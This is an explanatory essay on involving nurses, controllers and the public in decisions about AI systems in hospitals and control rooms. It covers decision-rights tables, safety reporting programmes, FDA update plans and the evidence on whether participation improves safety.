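People who raise problems also need protection. German law forbids employers from obstructing works council members or disadvantaging them because of their role. American law protects most private-sector employees who act together over working conditions, but not supervisors. A charge nurse who assigns colleagues' work may count as a supervisor, although she is often the person who sees how an alert affects the whole ward.

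Finally, the decision-maker should give participants written reasons for rejecting a proposal. German employers with more than 100 staff in an establishment must give written reasons when they reject a works council's proposals for securing jobs, which can include changes to working methods. "We kept the two-minute delay because a four-minute delay missed three urgent cases in the trial" gives nurses a reason they can check, unlike "We considered all feedback."

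### Trade secrets and security

Vendors may refuse to share test results or details of a model because competitors could use them. German law requires works council members and their experts to keep trade secrets that the employer has expressly declared confidential, which makes it harder for an employer to justify withholding such information. But if the hospital had validly classified the error rates as secret, a representative might know that the alert performs badly at night and be unable to tell the night nurses.

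A 1979 US Supreme Court case suggests a way to limit disclosure. A union at a Detroit power company wanted to see an aptitude test that its members had failed, but the company feared that the questions would leak. The company was willing to let a psychologist chosen by the union examine the test, and the Court ruled that it did not have to give the test directly to the union. An expert could likewise examine a vendor's model under a confidentiality agreement and tell the participants whether the vendor's claims are accurate.

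Before signing the contract, the parties should agree which facts can never be secret. These should include known failures, error rates and the steps for staff to take when the system is wrong, because people cannot work safely without this information.

Security can justify tighter limits on what participants are told, especially in a control room. Operators need to know that a false sensor reading can mislead the AI and how to recognise it, but they do not all need to know the exact signal an attacker would send. A few representatives with security clearance could examine that signal and confirm that the company has protected the system against it.

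### A decision-rights table for a hospital

The table below uses the sepsis alert as an example. "Agree" means the decision needs that party's consent. The operators are the nurses and physicians. They would act through elected representatives, except when they suspend the system during a shift.

| Decision | Operators | Engineers | Management | Regulator | Public representatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
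| Purpose: may the software order tests or only advise? | Agree | Advise on what is feasible | Agrees | Decides whether this use needs its approval | Agree |
| Task allocation: who checks and cancels orders? | Agree | Propose options | Agrees | Informed | Consulted |
| Alert threshold | Agree | Report errors at each setting | Agrees and provides staff | Informed | Agree |
| Release | Confirm that the agreed tests passed | Supply the results | Decides | Hold point, where the law provides one | Informed |
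| Suspension | The senior nurse or physician on duty can order it | Can order it for a technical fault | Can order it | Can order it, within its legal powers | Can demand a review |
| Major update | Agree if it changes their tasks or workload | Test it and list the changes | Decides | Hold point, where the law provides one | Agree if it changes the purpose or threshold |

The hospital would send everyone it consults the proposal and the test results at least 15 working days before deciding, and would answer each suggestion in writing. A decision made without these steps would not take effect, so management could not treat the consultation as a formality and apologise later.

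To prevent a deadlock, the parties who must agree would have 20 working days to do so. If they did not, the dispute would go to a panel similar to the German conciliation committee. Each party would name one member, and the parties would together choose an independent chair, who would vote only to break a tie. If they could not agree on a chair, an arbitration body named in advance would appoint one. The panel would have 10 working days to decide.

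In the earlier example, the lower threshold finds more sepsis cases but produces over three times as many alerts. Patients' representatives reject the higher threshold, and nurses reject the lower one unless they get more staff, which management refuses to pay for. The panel might order a four-week trial of the compromise that uses both thresholds. The other two members could still outvote the nurses, so the panel is not allowed to impose a workload heavier than nurses handled safely in the simulation.

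The existing arrangement would continue during a dispute. This favours whoever prefers it, but the deadlines limit stalling to 30 working days. Management could also abandon the project at any time, because nobody should be able to force a hospital to release software that it considers unsafe and would be responsible for.

The automatic orders are deliberately easier to suspend than to release. One senior nurse can stop them at 3 a.m. without finding a manager. Because patients might then have no working alert, staff would return to a manual screening routine they had practised. An incident review committee would examine the nurse's decision within three days.

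"Major" may be the hardest term in the table to define. If the engineers alone decide which updates are major, they will classify few that way. Either the engineers or the operators could therefore classify an update as major, and any update that changed the number of alerts by more than 10% when run on old patient records would automatically count as major.

If the table is only hospital policy, management can rewrite it as soon as it causes trouble. The hospital and the nurses' union could put the operators' rights into their contract, but patients do not sign it, so their rights would need a separate legal basis, such as the hospital's founding statutes or a condition of its public funding.

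A nuclear control room would need different entries. The regulator would have a hold point before release and before any update that could affect safety, and the public representatives would come from nearby towns. Operators could switch off an AI that gives them advice, but not the automatic protection system that shuts down the reactor, because its designers automated the shutdown so that nobody could delay it.

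## How can the division of work be changed after a system enters service?

An agreement on roles, such as the decision-rights table for the sepsis alert, fits the software, staffing and skills that an organisation has when people sign it. All of these change later, often without anyone asking whether the roles still make sense, and staff then have no chance to object. Duke, by contrast, changed its nurses' role openly when it dropped some of their Sepsis Watch calls after complaints.

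### How a role changes without a decision

Operators adapt a system to their work after it enters service. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, argues that management's rules take effect only as far as they enter everyday practice, which depends more on conventions that develop gradually. In 2008, Ross Koppel and his colleagues studied American hospitals where nurses had to scan a patient's wristband and the drug before giving it. They found 15 kinds of workaround, including sticking spare copies of wristband barcodes to carts and door frames. The 31 causes they identified included soaked wristbands and failing scanner batteries. When nurses scanned a spare copy, the computer still checked that the drug matched the barcode, but it could not confirm which patient was in the bed.

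Skills can fade once a machine does part of the job. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use AI that points out possible growths during some colonoscopies. In procedures without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after. This was not a randomised trial, and a heavier workload or different patients could explain part of the fall.

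Which skills an organisation tests also matters. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues reported that 16 airline pilots in a simulator could still fly by hand fairly well, but had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. A test of manual flying alone would have missed these problems.

Staffing can fall below the level the roles were designed for, even when no post is cut. On the night of 1 July 2002, two controllers were on duty in Zurich. One was resting, a practice managers had tolerated for years on quiet nights, which left the other working two positions, a job designed for two people. Maintenance had also put his visual collision warning and main telephone lines out of service. Two aircraft collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, and 71 people died. According to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation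 Safety Culture* (2024), this accident and a runway collision in Milan a year earlier convinced European aviation that good procedures were not enough without a culture that supported them.

A software update can change a person's job overnight. In October 2015, for example, a Tesla update let many private cars already on the road steer themselves on motorways. Drivers who switched the feature on had to supervise the steering instead of doing it. They could leave it off, but a nurse usually has to work with whatever version the hospital installs.

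Organisations can look for signs of such changes in their own data. *The Role of Safety Management Systems (SMS)* (Ziakkas, Bokas and Henneberry, 2026) suggests tracking how often people override an AI system and how often the two disagree. The paper is conceptual and does not test these measures. They can also be ambiguous, because if overrides fall by half, the AI may have improved or operators may have stopped checking it. Planting errors in a simulation would help show whether operators are still checking.

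Official accident data are less useful for this. *AEGIS*, a paper on overseeing medical AI that changes over time, points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual loss of performance, because it is not a reportable event. The people who use the system may notice the loss first, but they need to be able to say so safely.

### How the Aviation Safety Action Program works

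American airlines and repair companies can set up an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) to collect such reports. It began as a test with the pilots of one airline, according to FAA's *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*. The current procedure is in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), an advisory circular:

1. The company, the FAA and usually a union sign an agreement. It can cover pilots, mechanics, flight attendants, dispatchers and ramp workers.
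2. An employee reports a safety problem, which may include the employee's own mistake. The programme's manager records it and sends it to a review committee.
3. The committee has one member each from management, the employees and the FAA. They decide whether to accept the report, and may investigate and interview people.
4. They agree on corrective action. For an individual, this might be training or counselling, which the employee must complete to keep the programme's protection. For a fault in the company's procedures or equipment, they send a recommendation to the head of the department concerned.
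5. The manager follows up on the company's response. Once a year the committee checks whether its corrections have worked, and whether a later change to a manual, checklist or training course has undone them.

The three members must reach a consensus, meaning each can accept the decision even if it is nobody's first choice. If they cannot agree about a possible violation, or about someone's medical fitness or qualifications, the FAA member decides whether to accept the report. The FAA takes no action against an employee over an accepted report. The company may not use the report for discipline either, but it can discipline someone based on evidence it obtained independently.

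Employees therefore help decide how to treat a report, but they have much less power over the system that caused the problem. The company may carry out, change or decline the committee's recommendations about its procedures, but must record its reason if it declines. If a crew reported that an AI assistant interrupted them during landing, the committee could recommend silencing it below a certain height, but the airline could refuse. The assistant's developer would not have a seat on the committee. A hospital that copied the programme could include the developer when the committee discusses the software, but exclude it from decisions about individual staff.

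NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, protects the people who report to it mainly by keeping their identities confidential. In 1974 a TWA flight hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. A United crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake six weeks earlier, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots. The FAA funds the system, but NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could punish them.

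NASA removes names and other identifying details before it adds a report to a public database. The FAA does not fine someone or suspend a licence for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days and meets certain other conditions. NASA can notice the same problem at several airlines and send an alert, but it cannot order a correction. It also cannot ask a reporter further questions once it has removed the identifying details. An ASAP committee can ask those questions and can follow one company's correction for years.

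Hospitals that use AI would need both kinds of reporting. If 100 hospitals use the same software and each sees one odd recommendation, every local committee might treat its own case as a fluke.

### Just culture

Both programmes depend on just culture, the principle that an organisation does not punish people for honest errors but does act on gross negligence and deliberate harm. European aviation law protects people whose actions are "commensurate with their experience and training". Under the FAA's circular, ASAP does not cover reckless conduct, defined as gross disregard for safety or deliberate indifference to it. The circular also excludes reports that involve crime, drugs, alcohol or intentional falsification.

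Reports of deliberate but well-meant rule-breaking are the hard cases. The FAA generally excludes a report if the employee knew that the conduct broke a regulation or statute. The circular's main text also covers conduct that is "otherwise prohibited", which might include breaking company rules, though its definitions mention only legal requirements. A narrow exception covers pilots who break a rule in an emergency. A nurse who scans a barcode from a door frame knows that she is breaking the hospital's rule, so a strict reading would exclude her report, even though workarounds like hers are among the best evidence that a role has changed.

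The psychologist James Reason proposed asking whether a comparable colleague would probably have done the same in the same situation. If half the ward uses the barcode on the door frame, punishing the nurse who reported it will leave the wristbands and scanners as they are and teach the others to keep quiet. A yes to Reason's question suggests that the system should be corrected first, though it does not excuse everything, since a whole ward can become careless. A committee that includes an employee representative is better placed to apply this test than a manager who also approved the staffing.

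Organisations can check whether staff believe these promises. Almost all European air traffic providers have used a questionnaire that covers eight aspects of safety culture, including just culture and reporting. If a unit's answers on that aspect are poor, a low number of reports would be a bad sign, because staff may be keeping problems to themselves.

### What a report about AI should record

An ordinary incident form records what the person did, but a form for incidents involving an AI system also has to show what the person could have done. The invented example below concerns a sepsis alert that orders a blood test after two minutes unless a nurse cancels it.

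| What to record | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| What the system proposed or did, with its version and the data it used | At 02:10 version 3.2 flagged a patient because of a fast heart rate, and at 02:12 it ordered the test | Shows whether an update or a bad reading contributed |
| What the operator knew and could see | The nurse knew the patient was in pain after surgery; the screen showed only "high risk" | Separates a poor judgment from missing information |
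| Who acted, and who had authority to stop it | The software ordered the test; the nurse or physician could cancel it | Shows whether the agreed roles matched the event |
| Whether the operator could realistically have intervened | She was helping another patient from 02:08 to 02:15 and had no portable screen | Shows whether the right to cancel existed in practice |

The software should fill in the version, times and data automatically so that a nurse does not have to reconstruct them after a night shift. The nurse still has to supply most of the second and fourth answers.

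The last question is the easiest to answer unfairly because, as in the storm example, a two-minute veto period does not mean that anyone had time to use it. The committee should compare the time available with what the nurse was doing, and check how often other nurses manage to cancel an order in similar conditions. If they rarely do, the committee should change the delay or the staffing before sending anyone for training.

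### How the FDA handles updates

A manufacturer normally needs the FDA's permission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law lets manufacturers request permission in advance for certain future changes through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance on these plans for AI. The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the previous version of that guidance, explains the plan's three parts: a list of specific changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

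The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Later, the manufacturer might retrain the model on new data and compare the new model with the plan's criteria. If it passes, the manufacturer can release it without another application. If it fails because of the change itself, the manufacturer must record the failure and hold the change back, according to Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of the earlier version of the guidance. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application. The guidance includes a flowchart for deciding whether one is needed (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

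Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, was updated under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* explains that the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the shares of people with and without the disease, respectively, whom it classifies correctly). The developers also had to show that it was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

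These tests cover the device's performance, which is only part of what a change in roles involves. Healthcare Dive describes one of the FDA's examples, in which a manufacturer retrains an intensive care alarm to give fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies. This update could be entirely good for patients, but nurses who had learned to check every patient after an alarm might now make fewer checks, and a manager might assign each nurse more patients. The plan would not require anyone to consider either effect.

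Plans can also allow updates that install automatically or differ between hospitals. A nurse who works at two hospitals might then use two tools that have the same name but behave differently. The FDA wants manufacturers to state in the plan whether updates will be automatic or local, and recommends telling users what has changed.

Few devices have such plans so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. Of those plans, 74% reported how the manufacturer would notify users. Within that group, 70% relied at least partly on changes to the labelling or instructions, and 33% on a notice in the software, where a busy nurse would probably see it. Software notices therefore appeared in only about a quarter of all the plans. A revised instruction manual is a poor way to tell night-shift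 staff that their work has changed, though the published summaries may leave out some arrangements.

The EU's AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment for a substantial modification unless the provider defined the change in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the act does not specify how detailed that definition has to be.

### Which changes should reopen the agreement on roles?

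An organisation needs its own triggers for reopening the agreement, because a change can satisfy the regulator and still alter people's work. Reopening it after every update would exhaust the participants, who would soon approve updates without reading them. The numbers below are suggested starting points, and a ward or control room should adjust them after a year's experience.

| Trigger | Example |
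|---|---|
| The AI takes over a task, or acts where it used to ask | It orders a test that a nurse used to order |
| Operators have less time to intervene, or at least 10% more outputs to check | The veto period falls from two minutes to one |
| The screen no longer shows something operators use to check the AI | A new design hides the readings behind a score |
| The AI is used for new patients, places or staff | A tool tested in intensive care moves to an ordinary ward |
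| Staffing is below the tested level on more than 5% of shifts in a month | One nurse covers two nurses' patients at night |
| The override rate rises or falls by half within three months | Staff cancel 4% of orders instead of 8% |
| More than one in ten operators fails a yearly exercise without the AI | Controllers cannot reroute traffic by hand in time |
| Two separate reports describe the same workaround | Nurses on two wards silence the alert before rounds |

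The first four triggers should apply before a change takes effect, while the others reveal changes that have already happened. A security patch that passes its tests and affects none of these should be installed quickly. Operators should be able to invoke a trigger, as with major updates under the decision-rights table.

### An update that turns advice into action

In a hypothetical example, an intensive care unit uses a tool to help set the pump rate for norepinephrine, a drug that raises dangerously low blood pressure. Version 4 of the tool recommends a new rate, and the nurse sets the pump. After an update, version 5 changes the rate itself after 60 seconds unless the nurse stops it.

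This meets the first trigger, even if version 5 makes the same calculations as the previous version. The manufacturer's change control plan covers retraining but not control of the pump, so the manufacturer needs a new FDA authorisation. With that authorisation it can sell version 5, but the hospital still has to decide with its staff whether to use it.

The hospital must tell the nurses, including night and temporary staff, at least 15 working days before the decision. It must also tell the physicians who set the target blood pressure, the pharmacists, the technicians who maintain the pumps, and representatives of patients and families. The notice begins with the change in the nurse's job: "The pump will now change the dose unless you stop it." Once a trial starts, staff must tell each patient or family that the tool can adjust the drug.

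The unit needs a new test of whether nurses can stop a bad recommendation in 60 seconds, because the old results show only how accurate the recommendations are. According to the unit's logs, nurses refuse 16 of the 200 recommendations they receive each day, or 8%. In a simulation, nurses who each had two patients did not see 30% of the recommendations in time. If they miss good and bad ones at the same rate, about five changes a day (200 × 0.08 × 0.30) would go ahead that a nurse would have refused. Some of those refusals may be mistaken. But the tool may also perform worst when a patient suddenly deteriorates, which is when the nurse is busiest.

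In the logs, 150 of the 200 recommendations would change the rate by no more than 10%, and nurses refuse only three of these. One possible compromise is to let version 5 make only these smaller changes by itself, which would reduce the expected number of unwanted changes to 3 × 0.30, or about one a day. But five increases of 10% in a row would raise the dose by 61%, so the nurses ask for a second limit that requires the tool to get approval once its own changes have moved the dose by 20% within an hour. The unit repeats the simulation with both limits and includes a faulty blood pressure sensor and a lost connection.

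Under the decision-rights table, the senior nurse or physician on duty can already stop automatic changes for the whole unit, and engineers can stop them for a technical fault. The bedside nurse can now stop them for her own patient without asking permission. After any suspension, the pump sounds an alert and keeps its current rate, because cutting off the drug could make the patient's blood pressure collapse. The review that follows uses the same rules on honest errors as the review of any other report.

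The unit can return to the old arrangement by using a setting that limits Version 5 to making recommendations. The unit checks that this setting works before the trial and every month during it. Going back can be quick if someone has prepared for it. In November 2025, Airbus warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data in about 6,000 A320-family aircraft, and airlines returned most of them to an earlier version of the software within days. An old version can have its own faults, so the hospital has to know which corrections it would lose by going back.

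The trial lasts eight weeks. Automatic pump adjustments then end unless the nurses, management and patients' representatives agree to continue them, so the old roles return without anyone having to argue for them. During the trial, each nurse works one shift a month in which the tool only recommends adjustments, and attends some practice sessions without the tool. Management promises not to reduce staffing until the trial is over. If it gave every nurse a third patient because the pumps adjusted themselves, the hospital could turn off automatic adjustment in a minute but might need months to hire enough nurses to return to the old workload.

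## Does participation make systems safer, and why does it fail?

Participation usually makes people more willing to accept a system, and it helps designers find faults. Its effect on project costs is mixed, and few studies have measured its effect on accidents or injuries. People often confuse these outcomes, for example by citing a survey of satisfied users as evidence of safety.

| Outcome | Example for a sepsis alert | Evidence that participation improves it |
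|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Nurses are willing to use the alert | Fairly strong, but mostly from surveys |
| Usability | Nurses can read the alert and cancel an order without mistakes | Good for finding faults, weaker for the finished system |
| Project cost and delay | The hospital installs the alert on time and within budget | Mixed |
| Harm | Fewer patients die or suffer injury from missed sepsis or needless treatment | Very little direct evidence |

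Improving one outcome can worsen another. Nurses who helped design an alert might trust it more and check it less, which would raise acceptance but could also increase harm.

### What the reviews found

Most of the evidence comes from ordinary business software. In *User Involvement and MIS Success* (1984), Ives and Olson judged the research too weak to guide managers on how much to involve users. Bano and Zowghi (2014) reviewed 87 studies published from 1980 to 2012 in *A Systematic Review on the Relationship between User Involvement and System Success*. They report 52 studies with positive results, 12 with negative and 23 with uncertain results in the abstract, but 59, 7 and 21 in the main text. Most results were positive in both versions, but these counts don't measure the size of the benefit.

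In *Understanding the Influence of User Participation and Involvement on System Success*, Abelein and Paech (2013) collected 50 studies that correlated how a project was run, including users' participation, with its success. The correlations were positive in 47 studies, and at least one was negative in the other three. They ranged from −0.47 to 0.69 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the average result is a poor guide to any particular project. In *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development*, He and King (2008) combined 82 studies and called participation "minimally-to-moderately beneficial". The reviews share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

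The evidence that participation helps is strongest for users' acceptance of a system. He and King found that participation had larger effects on users' attitudes and behaviour than on productivity. About half of the success measures in Abelein and Paech's review concerned user satisfaction, and the studies linking satisfaction to participation covered 4,476 people. However, the same person often reports both their involvement and their satisfaction with the result, and people who have spent months on a project have a reason to think well of it.

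On usability, *The effect of user engagement on system success*, an earlier meta-analysis of 25 studies, found a moderate positive correlation between participation and system quality. Trials with users also expose specific faults, such as the windows that could hide an aircraft on the FAA's STARS display. Bano and Zowghi excluded studies that dealt only with the user interface, so their review provides little evidence on whether people make fewer mistakes with a system that users helped to design.

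The evidence on cost and delay is mixed. *Don't underestimate the problems of user centredness in software development projects* (Heinbokel, Sonnentag and colleagues, 1996) reported on 29 projects in Germany and German-speaking Switzerland. Projects with more user participation tended to be doing worse six to 12 months later, when the researchers followed up. Participation had a correlation of −0.47 with overall success, but with only 26 projects left in the study, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to −0.1. Its correlation with finishing on time and within budget was −0.31, which was not statistically significant. Most of the raters were developers, who may have seen users' requests as a nuisance. The study also did not test whether the finished software was easy to use.

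None of the success measures in Abelein and Paech's review concerns harm, but controlled studies of other kinds of participation have measured it, with mixed results. In 1996 Nils Petter Gregersen and colleagues compared ways of reducing road accidents among drivers at a Swedish telephone company. Accidents fell most among drivers who met in groups to discuss the risks and decide what to do about them. In 2008 Eija Haukka and colleagues reported a randomised trial in 119 Finnish municipal kitchens. Workers in about half the kitchens identified strenuous tasks and made around 400 changes, but they had no less pain than workers in the other kitchens. In 2017 Rebecca Lawton and colleagues reported a trial on 33 English hospital wards, where having staff act on patients' safety reports did not significantly reduce harm.

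These trials did not involve AI or control room design, so they are only indirect evidence. They show that researchers can measure the effect of participation on harm, and that sensible changes do not always reduce harm. In de Troya and colleagues' hazard analysis of the Dutch welfare software, outsiders helped to find hazards, but this prevents harm only if somebody then removes them.

### Better-run organisations may also consult more

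Suppose 100 hospitals introduce the same alert and participation has no effect on safety. Fifty are well run and have two serious incidents a year each, while the other 50 have four. Forty of the well-run hospitals consult their staff, but only ten of the others do. The hospitals that consult would average 2.4 incidents a year ((40 × 2 + 10 × 4) ÷ 50) and the rest would average 3.6. A researcher who compared the two groups would find a third fewer incidents where staff took part, but the whole difference would be due to better management.

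This selection effect can also make participation look less effective than it is. A manager whose project is in trouble may bring in users to rescue it, which could explain some of the poor results that Heinbokel and colleagues found. Hospitals that listen to their staff may also record more incidents because people are less afraid to report them.

Most recent research on workers and AI doesn't establish cause and effect. The OECD reports that European companies that adopt AI tend to have better working conditions if their workers have some form of representation. But the data describe companies at one point in time, and the companies with representation may have been better employers before they adopted AI.

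*The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, by Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, compared surveys of managers and works council members in Germany from 2024 and 2025. Both groups reported growing acceptance of AI, perhaps because employees had used it more themselves. In both years, relations between managers and councils were cooperative in some companies and full of conflict in others. According to heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation*, employees' acceptance often depends on whether the works council is involved.

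The EU's workplace safety agency has published case studies of AI that manages workers. One manufacturer involved its workers throughout, and the agency credits this with reducing stress, according to the magazine *Safety+Health*. But one case cannot show what would have happened without the workers' involvement. A project described in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker voice and AI adoption* may provide better evidence by combining company records with new surveys of employers. The project runs until September 2028 and studies which AI systems companies adopt and how they use them, so it may not show whether participation reduces accidents.

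### How much participation is there to test?

Participation cannot do much for safety if the participants decide very little. Delgado and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 projects, asking why each involved people, what was open to discussion, who took part and how. They distinguished four degrees of influence. People who are consulted state their preferences, and people who are included discuss options that others have drawn up. Collaborators help create the options, and owners also decide how the project's decisions are made.

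All 80 projects let people shape the user interface. Only eight let them influence the AI model, for example the score at which it raises an alert, and only eight involved them in deciding the system's purpose. Of the 68 projects that used methods such as interviews, surveys and role-play, 57 engaged with people just once. One researcher said that "participatory" work often involved people for only two hours.

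None of the projects let participants reject AI altogether. This finding partly reflects how the reviewers chose their sample, since a project that dropped AI after its first meeting would probably not have led to a paper on participatory AI.

It is unclear whether practice has improved since then. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) still describes most participatory efforts as limited in scope. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) is more encouraging. In its atlas of 131 projects, people most often helped define the problem, evaluate the system or govern it. But the atlas includes only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, so it excludes many of the weak ones. The searches also relied mainly on English and German websites. To find out whether the proportions have changed, someone would have to repeat the 2023 review on newer papers.

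### Token consultation

Mona Sloane and her colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. A nurse whose corrections help to retrain a sepsis model participates as work. She improves the product, often without knowing it, but has no say in what it does. In consultation, people give their views at moments the designers choose. Participation as justice means a lasting relationship in which people share power. Sloane and her colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's labour or a few meetings to make its system look democratic.

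Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, suggest why organisations can collect people's views for years without changing course. Officials have to document participation, so they record what fits their forms, such as the number of meetings and the concerns raised. An objection to the whole system does not fit, so they leave it out or record it as one preference among many. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap" and illustrate it with 22 documents on three American cases.

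In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, officials reported holding six meetings about a program that scores the risk of child abuse. They named caseworkers, service providers and a judge among the participants, but no document lists any of the families the program scores. In Detroit, the police had signed a contract for facial recognition before the public could comment. Residents later told the city council that the technology was racially biased, but the council voted for it. A 2021 ordinance now requires a hearing and a council vote before the police acquire new surveillance technology, except in emergencies, which the police define.

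Oakland, California, did better by requiring its council to consider the advice of a citizens' privacy commission before approving surveillance equipment, and to find that the benefits outweigh the costs. This is still consultation, because the council can reject the advice. The commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the city of withholding documents they had requested.

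The explanation is plausible, but three cases chosen to illustrate it cannot show how common the problem is. It is also hard to disprove, because Pandey and Saxena interpret even Oakland, which looks like an exception, as the same trap, with the dispute moving to whether officials obey the law. A stronger test would require stating beforehand what evidence would count against the explanation.

A legal duty to consult, as in Oakland, partly remedies token consultation, and co-decision is a stronger remedy. Both take time, and volunteers need paid staff to get information from an organisation. *The urban right to AI* (2026) adds that many participatory projects depend on training, facilitation, translation and continuing pay. An organisation that cannot afford these would do better to say that it is only informing people.

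### Other failures and the cost of fixing them

Participation can also fail when people join after the main decisions, because they can only comment on details. *The Right to AI* (2025) notes that delayed consultation often feels tokenistic. The organisation can invite people before it signs a contract, while it can still withdraw. They will have less to react to than if they had a working screen, and some will spend days on projects that never go ahead.

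Participants are also often unrepresentative. In 74 of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, the project's leaders chose the participants, and one interviewee described the method as "just talk to some of your friends". *RelAItionship Building* (2025), an analysis of recruitment for participatory AI, lists 24 papers that involved the people who use a system's output to make decisions, but only 14 that involved the people those decisions are about. A hospital could choose patients by lot and let nurses elect their representatives. This takes longer than asking for volunteers, and people chosen by lot will usually need more preparation.

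Participants may also present a defence of their jobs as a concern for safety. In the dispute over the third crew member in airliners, the pilots' unions had members' jobs to protect as well as passengers. The airlines had an interest too, because a smaller crew saved them a salary on every flight. Everyone should declare such interests, but an argument is not wrong because the person making it benefits from it. It helps to work out what would happen if an objection were right, and then test it. For example, if air traffic controllers say that a new tool will make them miss conflicts between aircraft, a simulation can test that. The employer can also guarantee jobs before the safety discussion starts, so that nobody has to present a worry about jobs as one about safety, but the guarantee may use up the savings that made the system attractive.

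Management pressure can be obvious, as when a supervisor sits in on a workshop, or it can come through targets. An industry researcher told Delgado and colleagues that targets "come from the top of the organization" and that getting participants' interests onto the agenda meant fighting with management. An outside chair, private sessions and anonymous votes make it easier to disagree. But managers cannot correct a factual mistake during a private session, and nobody can ask an anonymous objector for details.

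Some projects have the opposite problem and keep receiving new requirements until they run late or collapse. Changing requests from successive groups of controllers probably contributed to this in the FAA's Advanced Automation System. A project can set a deadline for new requests, but a serious hazard may come to light later. If hazards are exempt from the deadline, people will describe features they want as safety measures. Someone outside the dispute therefore has to judge which requests are really about safety, which adds to the project's cost.

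A group can also sincerely agree on an unsafe choice, as pilots might have done with the cockpit warning "Don't climb" if nobody had tried it in a simulator. The best protection is a test with pass marks that the participants cannot overrule. This gives the test's designers some of the power that co-decision was supposed to give participants. Participants could regain part of that power by helping to choose the scenarios and pass marks, as long as they do so before seeing any results.

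### A study that could test the safety claim

A fair test would have to assign participation at random. For example, 60 hospitals that plan to install the same sepsis alert could be split into three groups of 20. In the first group, managers and the vendor decide on everyone's role and inform the staff. In the second, they consult staff and patients and reply in writing, but the managers decide. In the third, the alert cannot start until representatives of staff and patients agree on the roles, and a panel settles deadlocks. The second and third groups get the same amount of paid time, so that any difference between them comes from the power to decide and not from extra attention.

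Five hospitals from each group start every three months, in random order. Every hospital also supplies its records from the year before. The researchers can compare each hospital with its own past and with hospitals that have not started yet, which helps separate the effect of the alert from that of a bad flu season. Because the groups are random, well-run hospitals are about equally likely to end up in each one.

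Before the first hospital starts, the researchers publish what they will measure:

- **Harm:** deaths and serious injuries from missed sepsis, late treatment or unnecessary treatment.
- **Near misses:** errors that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as an antibiotic order for an allergic patient that a nurse stopped.
- **Performance:** the share of planted errors that staff catch in a simulation.
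- **The other three outcomes:** acceptance, usability, and cost and delay, reported separately.

Staff who took part in the design may report more near misses because they feel safer doing so. Reviewers who do not know which group a hospital is in should therefore look for near misses in a random sample of patients' records. The researchers should also count harm from the date each hospital was due to start. If the hospitals in the third group spend six months negotiating, the result should include patients whom the alert would have saved in that time.

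Researchers would also need to check that the groups differed in practice. They could record every proposal from staff and patients, and whether it changed anything. If managers in the second group accepted nearly everything, or representatives in the third group signed whatever they were given, the study would not have compared consultation with co-decision.

Rare harm is the main obstacle. Suppose co-decision reduces harm by 20% compared with consultation. To have an 80% chance of detecting that at the usual 5% significance level, the consultation group would need roughly this many events:

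(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8)² ≈ 353

The value 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, 0.84 comes from the 80% chance, and 0.8 is the rate of harm under co-decision divided by the rate under consultation. The table uses invented rates to show how long 20 hospitals would take to reach the required number.

| Event | Per hospital per year | In 20 hospitals per year | Time to reach 353 |
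|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 50 | 1,000 | About 4 months |
| Serious harm | 5 | 100 | About 3½ years |
| Death | 0.5 | 10 | About 35 years |

These times are optimistic, because patients in the same hospital share staff and habits, so a study needs more patients to allow for that. The vendor might also replace the model several times in three and a half years, so the researchers would have to give every hospital the same updates and record when each update arrived.

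Accidents involving airliners and reactors are too rare for researchers to judge safety by counting them. Even ten years of American records contained too few accidents to settle the 1981 dispute over airline crews. Researchers in these industries therefore have to rely on simulations and near misses. Near misses are a good substitute only if whatever reduces them also reduces accidents, which may not be true of automation. An automated system could prevent hundreds of small slips a year and still make a rare failure harder for the crew to recover from.
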